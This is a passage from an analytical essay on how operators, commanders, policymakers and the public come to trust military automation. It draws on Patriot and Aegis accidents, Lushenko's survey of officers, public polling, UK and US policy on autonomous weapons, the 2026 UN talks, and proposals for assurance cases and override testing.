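The Air Force Research Laboratory later counted 10 aircraft and 11 pilots saved, with the most recent confirmed save in July 2020. That count is probably out of date. The U.S. Air Force's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (May 2026) described work to expand and upgrade the system but gave no new total.

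A save is unusually clear evidence that a machine works. The system acts so late that perhaps only one or two of these pilots would have recovered by themselves. The saves are much weaker evidence that pilots trust the system. A pilot who loses consciousness does not decide to rely on it, and as long as it is switched on, it will rescue pilots whether or not they like it. The saves show that the system deserves some trust, but they do not show that it is a trusted system, as the manufacturer calls it.

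Pilots would have reason to distrust a system that took control when no crash was coming, especially while they were flying low on purpose. These interventions are called nuisance activations. Waiting until the last moment should make them rarer, because it gives the pilot as much time as possible to pull up first. But acting later leaves less height to spare if the map or the aircraft's measured position is slightly wrong. To find out whether pilots' trust is well calibrated, the Air Force would need to know how often the system intervenes needlessly and how often pilots override it when it is right.

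The F-16 system succeeds partly because of the task it performs. The ground does not move or disguise itself, the system does not have to tell friendly aircraft from enemies, and an unnecessary pull-up usually does much less harm than shooting down a friendly aircraft. Hawley places Patriot on a "dangerous middle ground", where automation is too unreliable to work alone but people cannot supervise it well. The F-16 system avoids this problem by fully automating one narrow task. A combat robot that has to tell enemies from friends cannot avoid it as easily, so the ten aircraft saved are weak evidence that soldiers could safely trust such a robot.

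### The errors nobody counted

The Tornado shootdown proved that a fully trained crew can miss a wrong label, and if Hawley is right about the F-18, a safeguard can lead to the launch it was supposed to prevent. One such accident is enough to justify changing a display or an order, but two are too few to give a good estimate of how often such failures will happen. If Patriot's 11 engagements in 2003 were a fair sample of its use in similar wars, a standard 95% confidence interval for the share that hit friendly aircraft would run from about 2% to 52%.

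Inquiries also start from disasters, so they miss the times when people handled the machine well. Suppose Patriot wrongly labelled 20 friendly aircraft as missiles during the war, and crews caught 18 of the mistakes. Catching 90% of the errors would make their trust look fairly well placed. If Patriot made only two such mistakes, the crews caught none. Both cases lead to the same three deaths and the same two inquiries. The near misses that crews described after the 1991 war suggest that there were more errors than shootdowns, but Hawley knew of them only as anecdotes.

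The services keep some of what they know secret. Central Command took more than 20 months to release its summary on the F-18, and the Navy withheld the names and punishments of those involved in the *Gettysburg* case. An armed force may have good reason not to tell an enemy which flight paths confuse its radar, but the crews who depend on the radar need to know. They also need a count of the friendly aircraft it has labelled as threats, including those nobody fired at.

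## How commanders, policymakers and the public decide how far to rely

A Patriot crew can at least see the radar screen, but the general who deploys the battery, the minister who funds it and the voters usually see a briefing, a demonstration or a news report, often months before or after the weapon fires.

Demonstrations are weak evidence of reliability. Suppose a contractor shows the route-clearing robot to a minister three times. In open ground, where it succeeds on 95% of missions, it has an 86% chance of succeeding all three times (0.95³). In woodland, where it succeeds on 70%, the chance is still 34% (0.7³). Three successes therefore do little to show whether the minister is buying 95% or 70% reliability, even if the contractor didn't choose the road.

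A report's overall success rate can also mislead if the mix of terrain changes. The robot succeeds on 90% of missions overall when 80% of them are in open ground. If 80% were in woodland instead, it would succeed on (0.2 × 95%) + (0.8 × 70%) = 75%, against 85% for the human team. A minister who remembered only the 90% could therefore send robots to a campaign in which the human team would succeed more often.

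Commanders, policymakers and the public also find it harder than operators to change their minds. An operator can switch a robot off in seconds, but a government that has bought several hundred has committed its budget and training to them for years. These groups risk legal, political and strategic damage even when a robot works exactly as designed.

### What senior officers want before they trust a weapon

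*AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an experiment on US officers who may soon make such decisions. In October 2023, Lushenko surveyed students at the Army and Naval War Colleges, from which the services draw their generals and admirals. Most of the students surveyed were aged 36 to 55. In an article for the Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US Military Academy, he reports nearly 100 good responses to what is evidently the same survey.

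Lushenko used a conjoint design, in which people rate a series of hypothetical cases whose features vary at random, so that the researcher can estimate each feature's separate effect on the ratings. Each officer read nine descriptions of a large war in which the US Army uses a new AI-enabled technology against a peer adversary. The descriptions varied the platform, its purpose, its precision, its autonomy, the civilians it killed, the US soldiers it saved, its contribution to the mission, the regulation that applied and which other country had adopted it. Officers rated their trust from 1 to 5, and he rescaled the answers to run from 0 to 1. The table gives the main effects in points on the original 1-to-5 scale.

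| Feature | Comparison | Change, 0–1 scale | Change, 1–5 scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian deaths | Highest number instead of 0–2 | −0.31 | −1.2 |
| Precision | Maximum instead of moderate | +0.11 | +0.4 |
| Autonomy | Full instead of shared with a person | −0.09 | −0.4 |
| Regulation | International instead of none | +0.09 | +0.4 |
| Purpose | Collecting intelligence instead of strikes | +0.07 | +0.3 |
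| Contribution to the mission | High instead of medium | +0.05 | +0.2 |

The platform and the other adopters made no clear difference. Full autonomy combined with strikes lowered trust by a further 0.12.

The officers' average trust ratings were mostly above neutral, although Lushenko presents them as sceptics. Fully autonomous systems averaged 0.59 (about 3.4 out of 5), and systems that shared control with a person averaged 0.68 (3.7). Officers trusted manually operated systems less than shared ones, so their trust did not simply rise with the degree of human control. The highest civilian toll lowered the average to 0.47, which is below neutral.

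The officers knew things that no commander knows in advance, such as how many civilians the weapon would kill. Trust, as willingness to be vulnerable, concerns outcomes that are still uncertain, so these ratings look more like judgments of known results. Lushenko argues that odd combinations of features reproduce some of the uncertainty of military planning, but the officers still knew how many civilians would die.

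The answers are useful when read as verdicts because they show what officers would look for in a report. One officer wanted precision above 95% for strike systems with no human to hold accountable. If that means the system is right 95% of the time, this threshold implies that a wrongful strike is 19 times as bad as letting a target go. Another would accept civilian casualties if the weapon saved at least as many American soldiers, though the civilians might propose a different ratio.

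The survey also doesn't match the article's claims, which are about AI in strategic decisions, such as those made in a crisis. Its scenario has Army forces using a technology in battle. The Modern War Institute version presents the results as evidence about partnership on the battlefield, which fits the question better. Lushenko expects attitudes to carry over between levels of war, and he invites anyone who disagrees to repeat the survey with strategic scenarios. Until somebody does, the results are better evidence about armed robots than about software that advises a president.

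Lushenko stresses international oversight, yet average trust was 0.67 under international rules and 0.66 under American ones, too close to tell apart. Having some rules seems to have mattered more than whose they were. Rules could raise trust because they make a weapon safer or because they spread the blame. Lushenko suggests that broad oversight may diffuse accountability and that political approval may shield commanders when things go wrong. If rules raise trust by spreading the blame, a commander's trust would rise even if the weapon made as many mistakes as before.

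Officers who favoured congressional approval trusted the technology more, by 0.14, though the estimate is imprecise. Lushenko did not assign that opinion at random, so the association doesn't show that a vote in Congress would increase trust.

In November 2023 he extended the experiment to nearly 500 cadets training to become officers at American universities. They were more trusting than the officers and more willing to work with less accurate systems, particularly when those systems contributed most to the mission. The next generation of commanders may set a lower standard for relying on these systems, or 20 years of service may make officers more demanding. A single survey of each group isn't enough to determine which explanation is right.

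### Supporting a system without trusting it

One officer told Lushenko, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is," but added that AI is a big part of the future. People can support a weapon they don't trust if they think the alternative is worse or that someone else will bear the risk. They can also trust a weapon to hit its target and still oppose it on legal or moral grounds.

Lushenko asked only about trust, so his survey can't measure the gap between trust and support. The nearest thing to evidence is a comparison with the studies of public support he reviews. In a 2016 study by Michael Horowitz, Americans became more supportive of fully autonomous weapons when international competition was a factor. The officers Lushenko surveyed did not trust the technology more when China or Russia had it. This would be expected if rivalry makes people feel they need a weapon without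 convincing them that it works. But regulation had the opposite pattern of effects. It raised the officers' trust and, in work by Kreps and colleagues, left public support unchanged. The studies asked different people different questions, so neither contrast proves much. A better test would ask the same officers both whether they trust a weapon and whether they support its use.

Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer (2025) criticise research on military AI for analysing trust too little. They treat trust as dependent on context, and Lushenko borrows their distinction between "autonomy in motion", meaning machines on the battlefield, and "autonomy at rest", meaning software in the war room. He also counts their work among the evidence that civilians and security analysts, like the officers he studied, prefer non-lethal uses of AI. The distinction fits poorly with his claim that attitudes carry over from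 one setting to the other.

Reliance also depends on who bears the risk. In 2017 Jacquelyn Schneider and Julia Macdonald reported that the soldiers who call in air support preferred aircraft with a pilot aboard when troops were under fire. Drone operators disputed the finding. Both groups may have been describing the same drones accurately from their own positions, since the soldiers were on the ground beneath them.

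None of these experiments sampled legislators or procurement officials. Their votes and contracts are public, but a vote to fund a weapon shows support for it and is almost no evidence of trust in it.

### What the public says, and how the question changes it

In 2026 the research firm Public First polled about 10,300 people online for Politico in Germany, Britain, France, the United States and Canada. According to a summary in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, 33% of Germans thought their government should allow AI systems that make life-and-death decisions on the battlefield, even if such systems were less transparent, compared with 26% in the other four countries. The share who wanted people to make these decisions ranged from 47% in Germany to 57% in Britain. If those were the two choices in a single question, about a fifth of Germans picked neither.

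Newsbeast's *Οι λαοί της Δύσης «βλέπουν» τον Γ’ Παγκόσμιο Πόλεμο να πλησιάζει*, a Greek report on what appears to be the same survey, dates the fieldwork to 6–9 February and gives the sample as more than 2,000 respondents per country. It also reports that Germany was the only one of the five countries where people, on balance, did not expect a world war within five years. So the country least worried about a world war was the most willing to accept autonomous weapons. This counts against the idea that fear of war drives acceptance, though five countries are too few to settle the question.

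As Kommersant reports it, the question combines autonomy and transparency, so someone who would accept an autonomous weapon that keeps a full record of its reasons, but not one that can't explain itself, has no good answer. Support might be higher if the question left out transparency, and lower if it mentioned the risk of hitting civilians.

In the survey, people in Britain, France, Germany and Canada broadly supported higher defence spending in principle, but support dropped noticeably when the question mentioned more debt, cuts to other services or higher taxes.

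Experiments find similar shifts for weapons. According to Lushenko's review, Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka found in 2023 that Americans' approval of fully autonomous weapons depended most on how prone they were to error, and that misidentifying targets reduced it most. Horowitz found that support rose when the weapons protected soldiers. A pollster could describe the same ship's gun as a machine that kills without human approval or as a defence that stops missiles faster than sailors can react. Both descriptions would be true. (The nine-country experiment by Horowitz and Kahn doesn't help here, because it tested whether people follow advice and not whether they approve of weapons.)

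In September President Trump directed U.S. departments to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in official correspondence and public communications, according to ExecutiveGov's *AFMC Issues Data Strategy & Implementation Plan*. In a poll, the official term would suggest something far more capable than a drone's target detector. Pollsters could easily measure how much the wording matters by giving each term to half the sample.

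Polls can't measure how reliable a weapon is. They are more relevant to the other half of the decision rule, the harm an error does, because voters are as entitled as engineers to an opinion on it. A useful poll would state error rates and ask how many wrongful deaths the country should risk to save one of its soldiers. Hardly any of the questions above do this.

### Britain reconsiders the human's part

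British policy since 2022 has required "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. The Ministry of Defence began reviewing its rules on autonomous systems in February 2026 because it thought them out of date, according to TecnoAndroid's *Armi autonome, il Regno Unito apre all'uccisione senza controllo umano*. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026), citing a Financial Times story, reported that by the end of May officials were considering whether to stop requiring that humans always choose the targets.

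The published wording is looser than that. An officer can set the area, the hours and the type of target, then leave a drone to find the tanks, and be involved in the attack without choosing any particular tank. Al Carns, then armed forces minister, said in an interview that it must be possible to take the human out of the process when necessary, because adversaries won't accept the same limits. *Βρετανία* (2026), an account of the interview in the Greek business newspaper Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος, reports that he saw no conflict between this and government policy. If he is right, ministers could allow much more autonomy without changing the policy's wording, so reading the policy would not reveal the change.

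The military case for autonomous targeting is strong where communications fail. Russian jamming cuts the link between Ukrainian drones and their pilots, so a drone that needs a person to approve its target becomes useless just as it arrives. Ukraine's Saker Scout instead uses computer vision to recognize and attack preset classes of military target. If a rule required every drone to break off when it lost its link, an enemy with a good jammer could stop every attack.

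Carns's other argument, that adversaries will ignore such limits, is weaker than it sounds. Holding fire is riskier against an enemy with autonomous weapons, and the decision rule accounts for that. But the enemy's weapons don't change how often a British drone mistakes a bus for a troop carrier. His argument can therefore justify accepting a higher error rate, but not the belief that the rate is low.

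In 2014 David Omand, a former head of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, chaired a commission that doubted whether autonomous weapons could safely tell civilians from combatants. He has since changed his mind, according to Vesti.bg's *Роботи с морал?*, which reports on an interview in the Guardian. He now thinks that developers can turn the moral rules armed forces already use into a form a machine can apply, with a person supervising the system but not approving each attack. This might well improve on a frightened or exhausted soldier's judgement, but it depends on the machine correctly identifying what it sees. In 2003 a Patriot crew had a defensible rule about anti-radiation missiles, but the system had mistaken a Tornado aircraft for one.

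The humanitarian case against removing the human begins with responsibility. Jessica Dorsey, who teaches international law at Utrecht University, told the Financial Times that doing so would put considerable pressure on the legal frameworks that govern military operations. Courts usually ask what a person knew when he chose a target. If no person chose it, they have to consider the officer who launched the drone or the engineer who trained it, and each can truthfully say that he didn't choose the target. In May two Ukrainian drones hit an oil facility in Latvia by mistake. Russian jamming may have caused the error. If so, conditions that make autonomy attractive, such as jamming, can also cause it to fail.

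Campaigners also object to the speed of targeting. In January 2026 the UK Ministry of Defence named 26 companies to develop software for Asgard, a programme meant to help the army find and strike targets faster and at longer range. Computer Weekly's *UK MoD awards more than two dozen contracts for AI targeting systems* reports that critics warn faster targeting will kill more civilians, and that the ministry says it does not intend to develop a fully autonomous weapon. A House of Lords committee had earlier urged caution, and the government replied that caution was already part of its approach.

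Evidence should be able to narrow the disagreement over civilian deaths, but Overton (2026), in *Autonomous military targeting*, criticizes the ministry for failing to record civilian harm. Without a count of the civilians its current methods harm, the ministry can't show that a new method harms fewer.

Britain has had a new prime minister and two new defence secretaries since the spring, according to *UK Military Drone and AI Programmes* (Drone Wars UK, 2026). *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (Cole and Wilkinson, 2026) says the new government has stepped up its ambitions for military AI. Whoever finishes the review will therefore work for ministers who want to move quickly.

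### American pressure to adopt

The US administration's 2027 budget, published in April, sets aside $54 billion for autonomous and remotely operated systems. Vesti.bg reports that former CIA director David Petraeus has complained that the country has no doctrine for autonomous formations. The Air Force plans to own more than 150 collaborative combat aircraft, uncrewed jets that fly alongside crewed fighters, by the end of the decade. The department has asked for nearly $1 billion to buy them in 2027, according to ExecutiveGov's *How the Air Force Is Deploying AI*. Directive 3000.09 still requires senior review for many autonomous weapons, but a budget like this creates an expectation that reviewers will approve them.

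Commanders are also getting AI that proposes plans. In Air Force experiments in 2025, two companies' systems produced more than 6,000 solutions to 20 battlefield problems within an hour, or about 300 per problem. At ten seconds each, a commander would need 50 minutes to review the options for one problem, so in practice software or staff would have to narrow the list first. The commander would then be relying on that software or staff, possibly without thinking of this as a decision to trust them.

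Not everyone in the armed forces is enthusiastic about military AI. A senior US special operations officer, quoted by Semafor, said troops must be "careful" that AI delivers violence only where they intend it. If an uncrewed jet could replace pilots on the most dangerous missions, delaying it would keep those pilots at risk, but neither that risk nor the officer's warning shows whether a particular aircraft is ready.

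### The UN talks at the end of 2026

States have been discussing limits on autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. They decide by consensus, so one country can block a proposal. The 2021 review conference sent the subject back to a group of experts, and the United States preferred a non-binding text, as Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter* reported at the time.

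The next review conference ended in Geneva in the early hours of 21 November 2026. Brazil and six other countries had proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument, and about 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon. The United States, Russia and Israel were opposed, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reported that Russian objections over procedure had forced organizers to cancel several formal meetings earlier that week.

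The compromise gives government experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend what legal force it should have. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) quotes the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, calling it a "significant achievement" and saying that a binding text is still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross called it a missed opportunity. Both descriptions are fair. In 2021 states agreed only to keep talking, and now they have agreed to produce an instrument. However, a non-binding declaration in 2028 would satisfy the mandate.

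The Red Cross wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that directly target people, and to restrict the rest. Banning unpredictable weapons would make much of the debate about trust a legal question, and the drafters would need to say whether a weapon's route has to be predictable or only its choice of target. They would also need to set a standard of proof, and the armed forces that want the weapons hold the test results. The smart minefield raises a problem for the ban on targeting people, because it attacks ships that have people aboard.

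Frustrated states could negotiate a treaty in another forum. In October, 163 states supported a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument. The vote took place in a committee of the UN General Assembly, where no country has a veto. Some observers and former military officials say governments should be ready to consider a separate process, according to InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026). Campaigners suggested the same in 2021, citing the ban on anti-personnel mines, which a group of willing states agreed first and then pressured others to join. Such a treaty could be strict and agreed quickly, but it would not bind the big producers that stayed out.

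Armed forces might benefit from binding rules. The officers Lushenko surveyed trusted regulated technology more, even when told that unregulated technology contributed a great deal to the mission. A treaty negotiator could cite this finding against the claim that rules hinder adoption. However, officers may favor rules partly because the rules protect them.

### Who benefits from talk of trust

Public statements about military AI in 2026 mostly treat a lack of trust as an obstacle. Former Air Force secretary Frank Kendall says simulations and exercises will be key to boosting trust between operators and the new uncrewed jets (Stassis, 2026, *Trust between operators, CCAs starts with simulations*). The current secretary, Troy Meink, wants an "AI-first force" (Collins, 2026, *DAF Issues New Workforce Plan to Build AI-Ready Force*). *Will airmen trust AI?* (Tucker, 2026) reports that getting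 leaders and operators comfortable with AI agents will take new doctrine, training and permissions. Its full headline adds that the service's future plans depend on the answer.

Industry is also arguing for trust in these systems. At an Air Force conference in September, Michael Hiatt, technology chief of the defence company Epirus, said that trust is crucial when crews have only seconds to stop a mass of drones, and described the challenge as "building that trust". *‘It’s not science fiction’* (Barrett, 2026) reports that he wants humans to begin inside the decision loop and end up outside it. He may be right about how little time crews have, but he works for a vendor with an interest in persuading them to use such systems.

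Metzinger suspected technology companies of using the phrase "trustworthy AI" to look ethical, and some military discussion of trust is open to a similar charge. If a service has already built its plans around a machine, asking how airmen can learn to trust it assumes that they should and treats refusal as a training problem. In his Modern War Institute article, Lushenko leans toward the same assumption when he offers leaders a "roadmap" for enhancing trust, although his data consist largely of officers explaining when they would withhold it. He notes elsewhere that military leaders set cultures and that people may adopt a technology partly for show, which makes it even harder to treat enthusiasm in the ranks as evidence that the technology works.

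This criticism doesn't apply to everyone who talks about trust. A force needs to ask how far it can trust a machine before it has grounds to reject it. Air Force Materiel Command's new strategy calls for measures of trustworthiness, and its plan requires the command to meet set criteria in each phase before starting the next. Those criteria concern adopting AI across the command rather than releasing a weapon, so they illustrate a step-by-step approach more than they provide a safeguard.

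In War on the Rocks' *A Rulebook for Surprises*, a test pilot of uncrewed jets reports that the aircraft sometimes does something unexpected that turns out to be right, so pilots can no longer treat every surprise as a fault. But the same software that distracts an enemy fighter could cause a collision with a friendly one. He wants a manual that grades tasks by how hard they are for the machine, gives the risk as a probability and identifies who is responsible for the machine's behaviour as conditions change. Without that, he writes, operators have no reason to trust these systems. He wants the Air Force to adopt the aircraft, but he also wants pilots to have the information they would need to refuse to use one on a given day.

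One way to tell whether a programme is informing people honestly or persuading them is to check whether it has said in advance which results would count against the machine and who could then stop it. At Fort Carson, for example, operators gave their robotic vehicles very low ratings for trustworthiness. An officer assigned to build trust would have to treat those ratings as a failure and try to raise them, while an officer assigned to evaluate the vehicles would want to know what the operators had seen.

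## How one group's trust becomes another group's assumption

An officer evaluating the Fort Carson vehicles might receive only the operators' average rating, without the incidents that led to it. Everyone who judges a robot depends partly on other people's accounts, and those accounts usually get shorter as they pass from group to group. The table follows accounts of the invented search vehicle, which found all 60 dummy mines over flat sand, from its developer to a minister.

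| Handover | Message | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Developer to certifier | "It found 60 of 60 dummy mines" | Earlier versions that missed mines; the designers' guesses about how crews would use it |
| Certifier to commander | "Approved for flat sand, weak currents and depths of 10 to 40 metres" | The chance that it misses up to 1 mine in 20; the types of mine nobody tried |
| Commander to operator | "Search the channel before the convoy sails" | The reasons for the limits; known faults that the training course omits |
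| Operator to all the others | "Lost position twice, repeated the search" | Mistakes nobody noticed, or that the crew corrected without writing them down |
| Officials to minister | "The navy has a certified minehunting robot" | The seabed, the failure rate and the software version |

Every message is true, but the minister could send the vehicle to a rocky strait without knowing that nobody had tested it there. She may also count the same evidence three times if the developer, the certifier and an admiral all vouch for the vehicle, because their endorsements are all based on results from the same 60 dummy mines.

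*Machine Failing* (2024), by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, gives a real example of information that never reached the operators. Before the 2003 war, testers found that Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles. Nobody corrected the fault or covered it in operators' training, and Patriot then made that mistake with the Tornado.

Information is also lost on its way back to developers. According to Ding, military operators usually staff the boards that investigate accidents, and they avoid examining a system's design because they do not want to implicate senior procurement officials. The 153-page official report on the *Vincennes* mentions the ship's captain more than 70 times but never mentions RCA, the company that developed Aegis. Counting names is a crude measure, since an inquiry into a decision to fire will naturally focus on the person who made it. Still, RCA's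 engineers would have learned little from the report about what to change.

### When each group relies on the other

Missing details do the most harm when two groups each assume the other has dealt with a danger. Certifiers approve a robot partly because an operator can override it, while operators rely on it because certifiers have approved it. Ministers then cite both the certificate and the operator to defend it.

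The override may exist formally but be of little practical use. Lyons and colleagues quote a 2013 statement by US road-safety regulators that several states' laws treated whoever switched on a self-driving vehicle as its driver, even if that person was not in it. That person can be blamed for a crash they were unable to prevent.

Public consent may depend on the override too. King's College London's *Trusted autonomous systems in defence* (2021) reports that opposition to lethal systems falls significantly when people are told the context and the description doesn't mention life-or-death decisions or machines acting without a human. Politicians therefore have a reason to stress the operator's role, whether or not anyone has measured how well operators perform it.

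Suppose a robot proposes 1,000 actions, of which 20 (2%) are wrong. In the certification trials, operators catch 90% of the wrong proposals, so they stop 18 and let 2 through. The certifier approves the system based on this 0.2% error rate. In service, operators know the robot is certified, check it less carefully and catch only 40%, so they stop 8 wrong proposals and let 12 through. The error rate is now 1.2%, six times the certified rate, although the robot has not changed. To get back to 0.2% with these operators, developers would have to cut the robot's own error rate from 2% to about 0.33%.

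The people involved might not notice. A crew that handles 100 proposals has about a 30% chance of letting no errors through (0.988¹⁰⁰), so many crews' experience would seem to confirm the certificate. Overrides would also fall from 18 to 8 per 1,000 proposals, so a commander who tracked them could conclude that the robot was improving and assign fewer people to watch it.

The drop from 90% to 40% is hypothetical, and a certificate alone may have a much smaller effect. In the nine-country survey experiment, describing the AI as extensively tested made people only slightly more likely to follow it. Boredom and workload could matter more. Lyons and colleagues cite a 2014 meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues, which found that when automation failed, performance fell most if the automation had been carrying out actions itself. People may therefore be least effective as a backup for the most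 autonomous robots.

### Ding's case against late feedback

In 1991 a Patriot battery failed to intercept an Iraqi missile that killed 28 American soldiers in their barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. Patriot's tracking lost precision when its computer ran for a long time. Technical specialists knew this and had written a correction, but they gave it low priority because they didn't expect crews to run the computer for so long without restarting it. Ding uses the case to argue that military software accidents often begin in acquisition, the process of specifying, developing and buying a system. An order to restart the computer regularly might also have prevented the deaths, so the failure lay partly in what the specialists told the crews.

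Ding mainly criticizes the "waterfall" development method, in which a contractor completes the requirements, design, coding and testing in sequence. Operators usually get to comment only near the end. By then, he argues, developers may have built a confusing display or overlooked a hazard that users would have predicted. Even if testing reveals the problem, changing the basic design costs too much. He cites a study of military aviation mishaps, according to which 70% to 90% of safety-related decisions are made in the concept stage.

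Ding compares his theory with two older ones. Normal-accident theory holds that accidents are inevitable in systems that are very complex and "tightly coupled", meaning that one fault quickly causes others. High-reliability theory holds that some organizations can run dangerous technology safely if they have experienced staff, learn from failures and defer to expertise. He objects that people who apply either theory to military software start only once a system is in service, after its developers have made most of the important decisions.

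To test his theory, he traced the causes of three accidents and looked for evidence that only his theory predicts. One example would be a known hazard that came from how the software was developed, did not make the system more complex, and could not have been removed by better training. He also checked whether poor development had created the complexity or weak crew performance that the older theories treat as causes of accidents. He deliberately chose accidents that other writers use to illustrate those theories.

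The crew of the *Vincennes* reported that a climbing airliner was descending. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at RCA in the 1970s, had wanted the Aegis display to show how fast an aircraft's altitude was changing. He lost the argument, so crews had to work out the change themselves during combat by comparing successive readings. This was a design fault, and Kahn and colleagues described none in their account of the shootdown.

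A rival explanation fits normal-accident theory better. Aegis may have automatically given the airliner a new track number and assigned its old one to a US Navy aircraft that was landing. When the crew asked about the old number, they would have received the Navy aircraft's altitude. Ding replies that designers should have foreseen the danger and made the system alert operators to the change.

In the Patriot case, he accepts that the false missile track before the F-18 shootdown fits normal-accident theory. He considers the Tornado shootdown better evidence for his own theory, because testers already knew of the fault. He also doubts that more experienced operators could have reduced the risk much. This doubt is less convincing, because waiting would probably have saved the Tornado, and practice with false alarms might have taught the crew when waiting was worth the risk.

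His third accident is the destroyer USS *John S. McCain*'s collision with an oil tanker near Singapore in 2017, which killed ten sailors. The ship's steering system used touch screens instead of mechanical throttles, and it was in a backup mode that let sailors at different stations take control. The team modernizing the system had not consulted the Navy's specialists in designing equipment for people. But the crew were also exhausted and poorly trained, as high-reliability theory would predict. The captain had got used to the backup mode partly because he could not understand some of the automatic functions, and that mode removed safeguards.

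For contrast, Ding examines the software that scheduled flights during the 2021 evacuation of Kabul. Kessel Run, the US Air Force's software unit, had developed it in short cycles with frequent feedback from users. When the number of flights overloaded the software, the team tested changes on a copy of the system, consulted users and deployed several fixes within 12 hours.

These cases support the claim that design contributes to accidents that investigators blame on crews. They are much weaker evidence that late feedback makes accidents more frequent. Ding describes the waterfall method as typical of military software, so it presumably also produced many systems that never had a serious accident. Estimating its effect would require accident rates for similar systems developed in different ways. Kessel Run is a single 17-day example, and it involved a scheduling tool, which could not cause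 an accident like the shooting down of an airliner. Ding acknowledges these limits, and that all the accidents he discusses had several causes.

Early consultation helps only if someone has the authority to change the design or delay the purchase. Jaffe, who had served in the Vietnam War on ships with forerunners of Aegis, raised his concern during development, but RCA did not act on it. Hawley tested an early Patriot display and joked that an insect could land on it and change the settings, but the Army had already spent the money and fielded the display anyway.

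Nancy Leveson, whose work on software accidents Ding calls seminal, wants developers of safety-critical software to analyze the requirements carefully before they build anything. In a report on nuclear command systems published by the Institute for Security and Technology (2020), she calls the idea that they must build something before they can know what to build "patently false". Ding himself doubts that continuous releases suit nuclear command. The two views are easier to reconcile if operators help to write the requirements. RCA could have tested Jaffe's idea with a mock-up and a few radar operators without putting unfinished software on a warship.

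### One body of evidence for every group

Tate says each group needs a separate argument, but if different offices write these arguments, they can become inconsistent. A single assurance case could instead give each group a different view. For the search vehicle, certifiers would see the trial records, commanders the chance of a missed mine, crews the signs that the vehicle had lost its position, and the minister the cost. All four views would show the same operating envelope, failure limit and software version.

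Tate says that software for managing assurance cases already exists, including tools for AI. A shared case is therefore practical, but this doesn't show that separate views of it lead to better decisions. *The Ecosystem of Trust (EoT)* (2023) recommends explaining the results to each group and warns that assurance cannot guarantee trust. It also says assurance should give everyone satisfying confidence "equally", which is a doubtful aim because, as Tate points out, a safety regulator may tolerate less risk than a manufacturer. Developers would write much of the shared case and probably pass the cost on to the buyer. They would also no longer be able to give each audience the figure that makes the system look best.

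Other proposals concern when to collect the evidence. Palmer, Selwyn and Zwillinger present the "Trust V" in their chapter on building and measuring trust, published in *Robust Intelligence and Trust in Autonomous Systems* (Mittu, Sofge and colleagues, 2016). Systems engineers commonly use a V-shaped diagram in which one arm runs down from requirements to detailed design and the other runs up from tests of parts to tests of the whole. Each test checks the design stage opposite it. If a navy applied this to trust, it would decide how to test crews' reliance on the search vehicle while still writing the requirements. That would take developers time early in the project and address part of Ding's complaint. But tests of the whole system with real crews would still come near the end, and a plan for measuring reliance is not evidence that crews will rely on the vehicle correctly.

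*A Framework for Discussing Trust in Increasingly Autonomous Systems* (2017), from the US research organization MITRE, separates a machine's competency from people's confidence in it. It notes that developers, buyers, regulators, operators and society form their views from what they observe, what others show them, and their own experience and culture. It proposes matching a machine's authority to the trustworthiness it has demonstrated. The paper reports no trial of this and relies on an analogy with twin-engined airliners, which regulators allow to fly farther from an emergency airport as confidence in their engines grows. But an engine failure is obvious to the pilots, while a robot can miss a mine without anyone knowing. Divers would suffer the consequences of any delay in expanding a robot's authority.

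*Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels* (2022) deals more directly with the handovers. A system reaches level 3 when a tester finds its performance acceptable and understandable, and level 4 when this holds across several conditions, including some that could cause errors. Level 5 requires the same judgement from an operator in a simulation, and level 7 from an operator in the real environment. Operators therefore have to judge the system themselves rather than rely on the tester's approval. But an operator may find a system acceptable and understandable and still miss its mistakes.

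### Testing the override

If a certificate depends on operators catching errors, the certifier needs to measure how many they catch. In the invented example, 20 planted errors spread across different crews would be enough to tell a 90% catch rate from a 40% one. Operators who catch 90% will almost always catch at least 14 of the 20, while operators who catch 40% will do so less than 1% of the time. But errors have to be as rare in the test as in service, because people watch more closely when they see mistakes often. At a 2% error rate, planting 20 errors takes 1,000 proposals. The armed force would have to set aside crew time for this test, and repeat it after crews had used the robot for some months.

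Tests with crews have sometimes been too easy. According to Ding, threats during sea tests of Aegis came only from a predictable area, and crews could tell that an event was about to begin when aircraft left the test area. A high catch rate under those conditions would be weak evidence of how well crews would do on an ordinary night watch.

Lyons and colleagues propose scenario training in which instructors gradually withdraw their help and operators practise with both good and poor communications, while testers set the machine morally difficult problems. They report no trial of the method. The US Army laboratory under Mezzacappa and colleagues has gone further by collecting data from soldiers, but has not yet published figures on reliance.

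### Re-approval after an update

In 2012 the Defense Science Board called for quick recertification of autonomous systems, using analysis to avoid the prohibitive cost of testing everything. For most updates, a certifier could repeat only the trials the change affects, but these can be hard to identify. A new menu on the search vehicle's display would leave the sonar results valid, but the trials in which 30 crews responded to a lost position would no longer count, because those crews had used the old menu. Crews' experience can also go out of date. If an update makes the vehicle worse in weak currents, its most experienced users may be the slowest to notice, because they have the most reason to trust it there.

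The Kabul software shows that a team can check and release a change within hours if it can first test the change safely and users are available to comment. In such a test, a missed mine would be harder to detect than a schedule that failed to load. Moving too slowly is also dangerous. At Dhahran, a correction already existed when the soldiers died. A certifier therefore has to compare the risk of releasing an update early with the risk of leaving the old fault in service. Crews bear both risks and also have to retrain.

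### Sharing reports of failures

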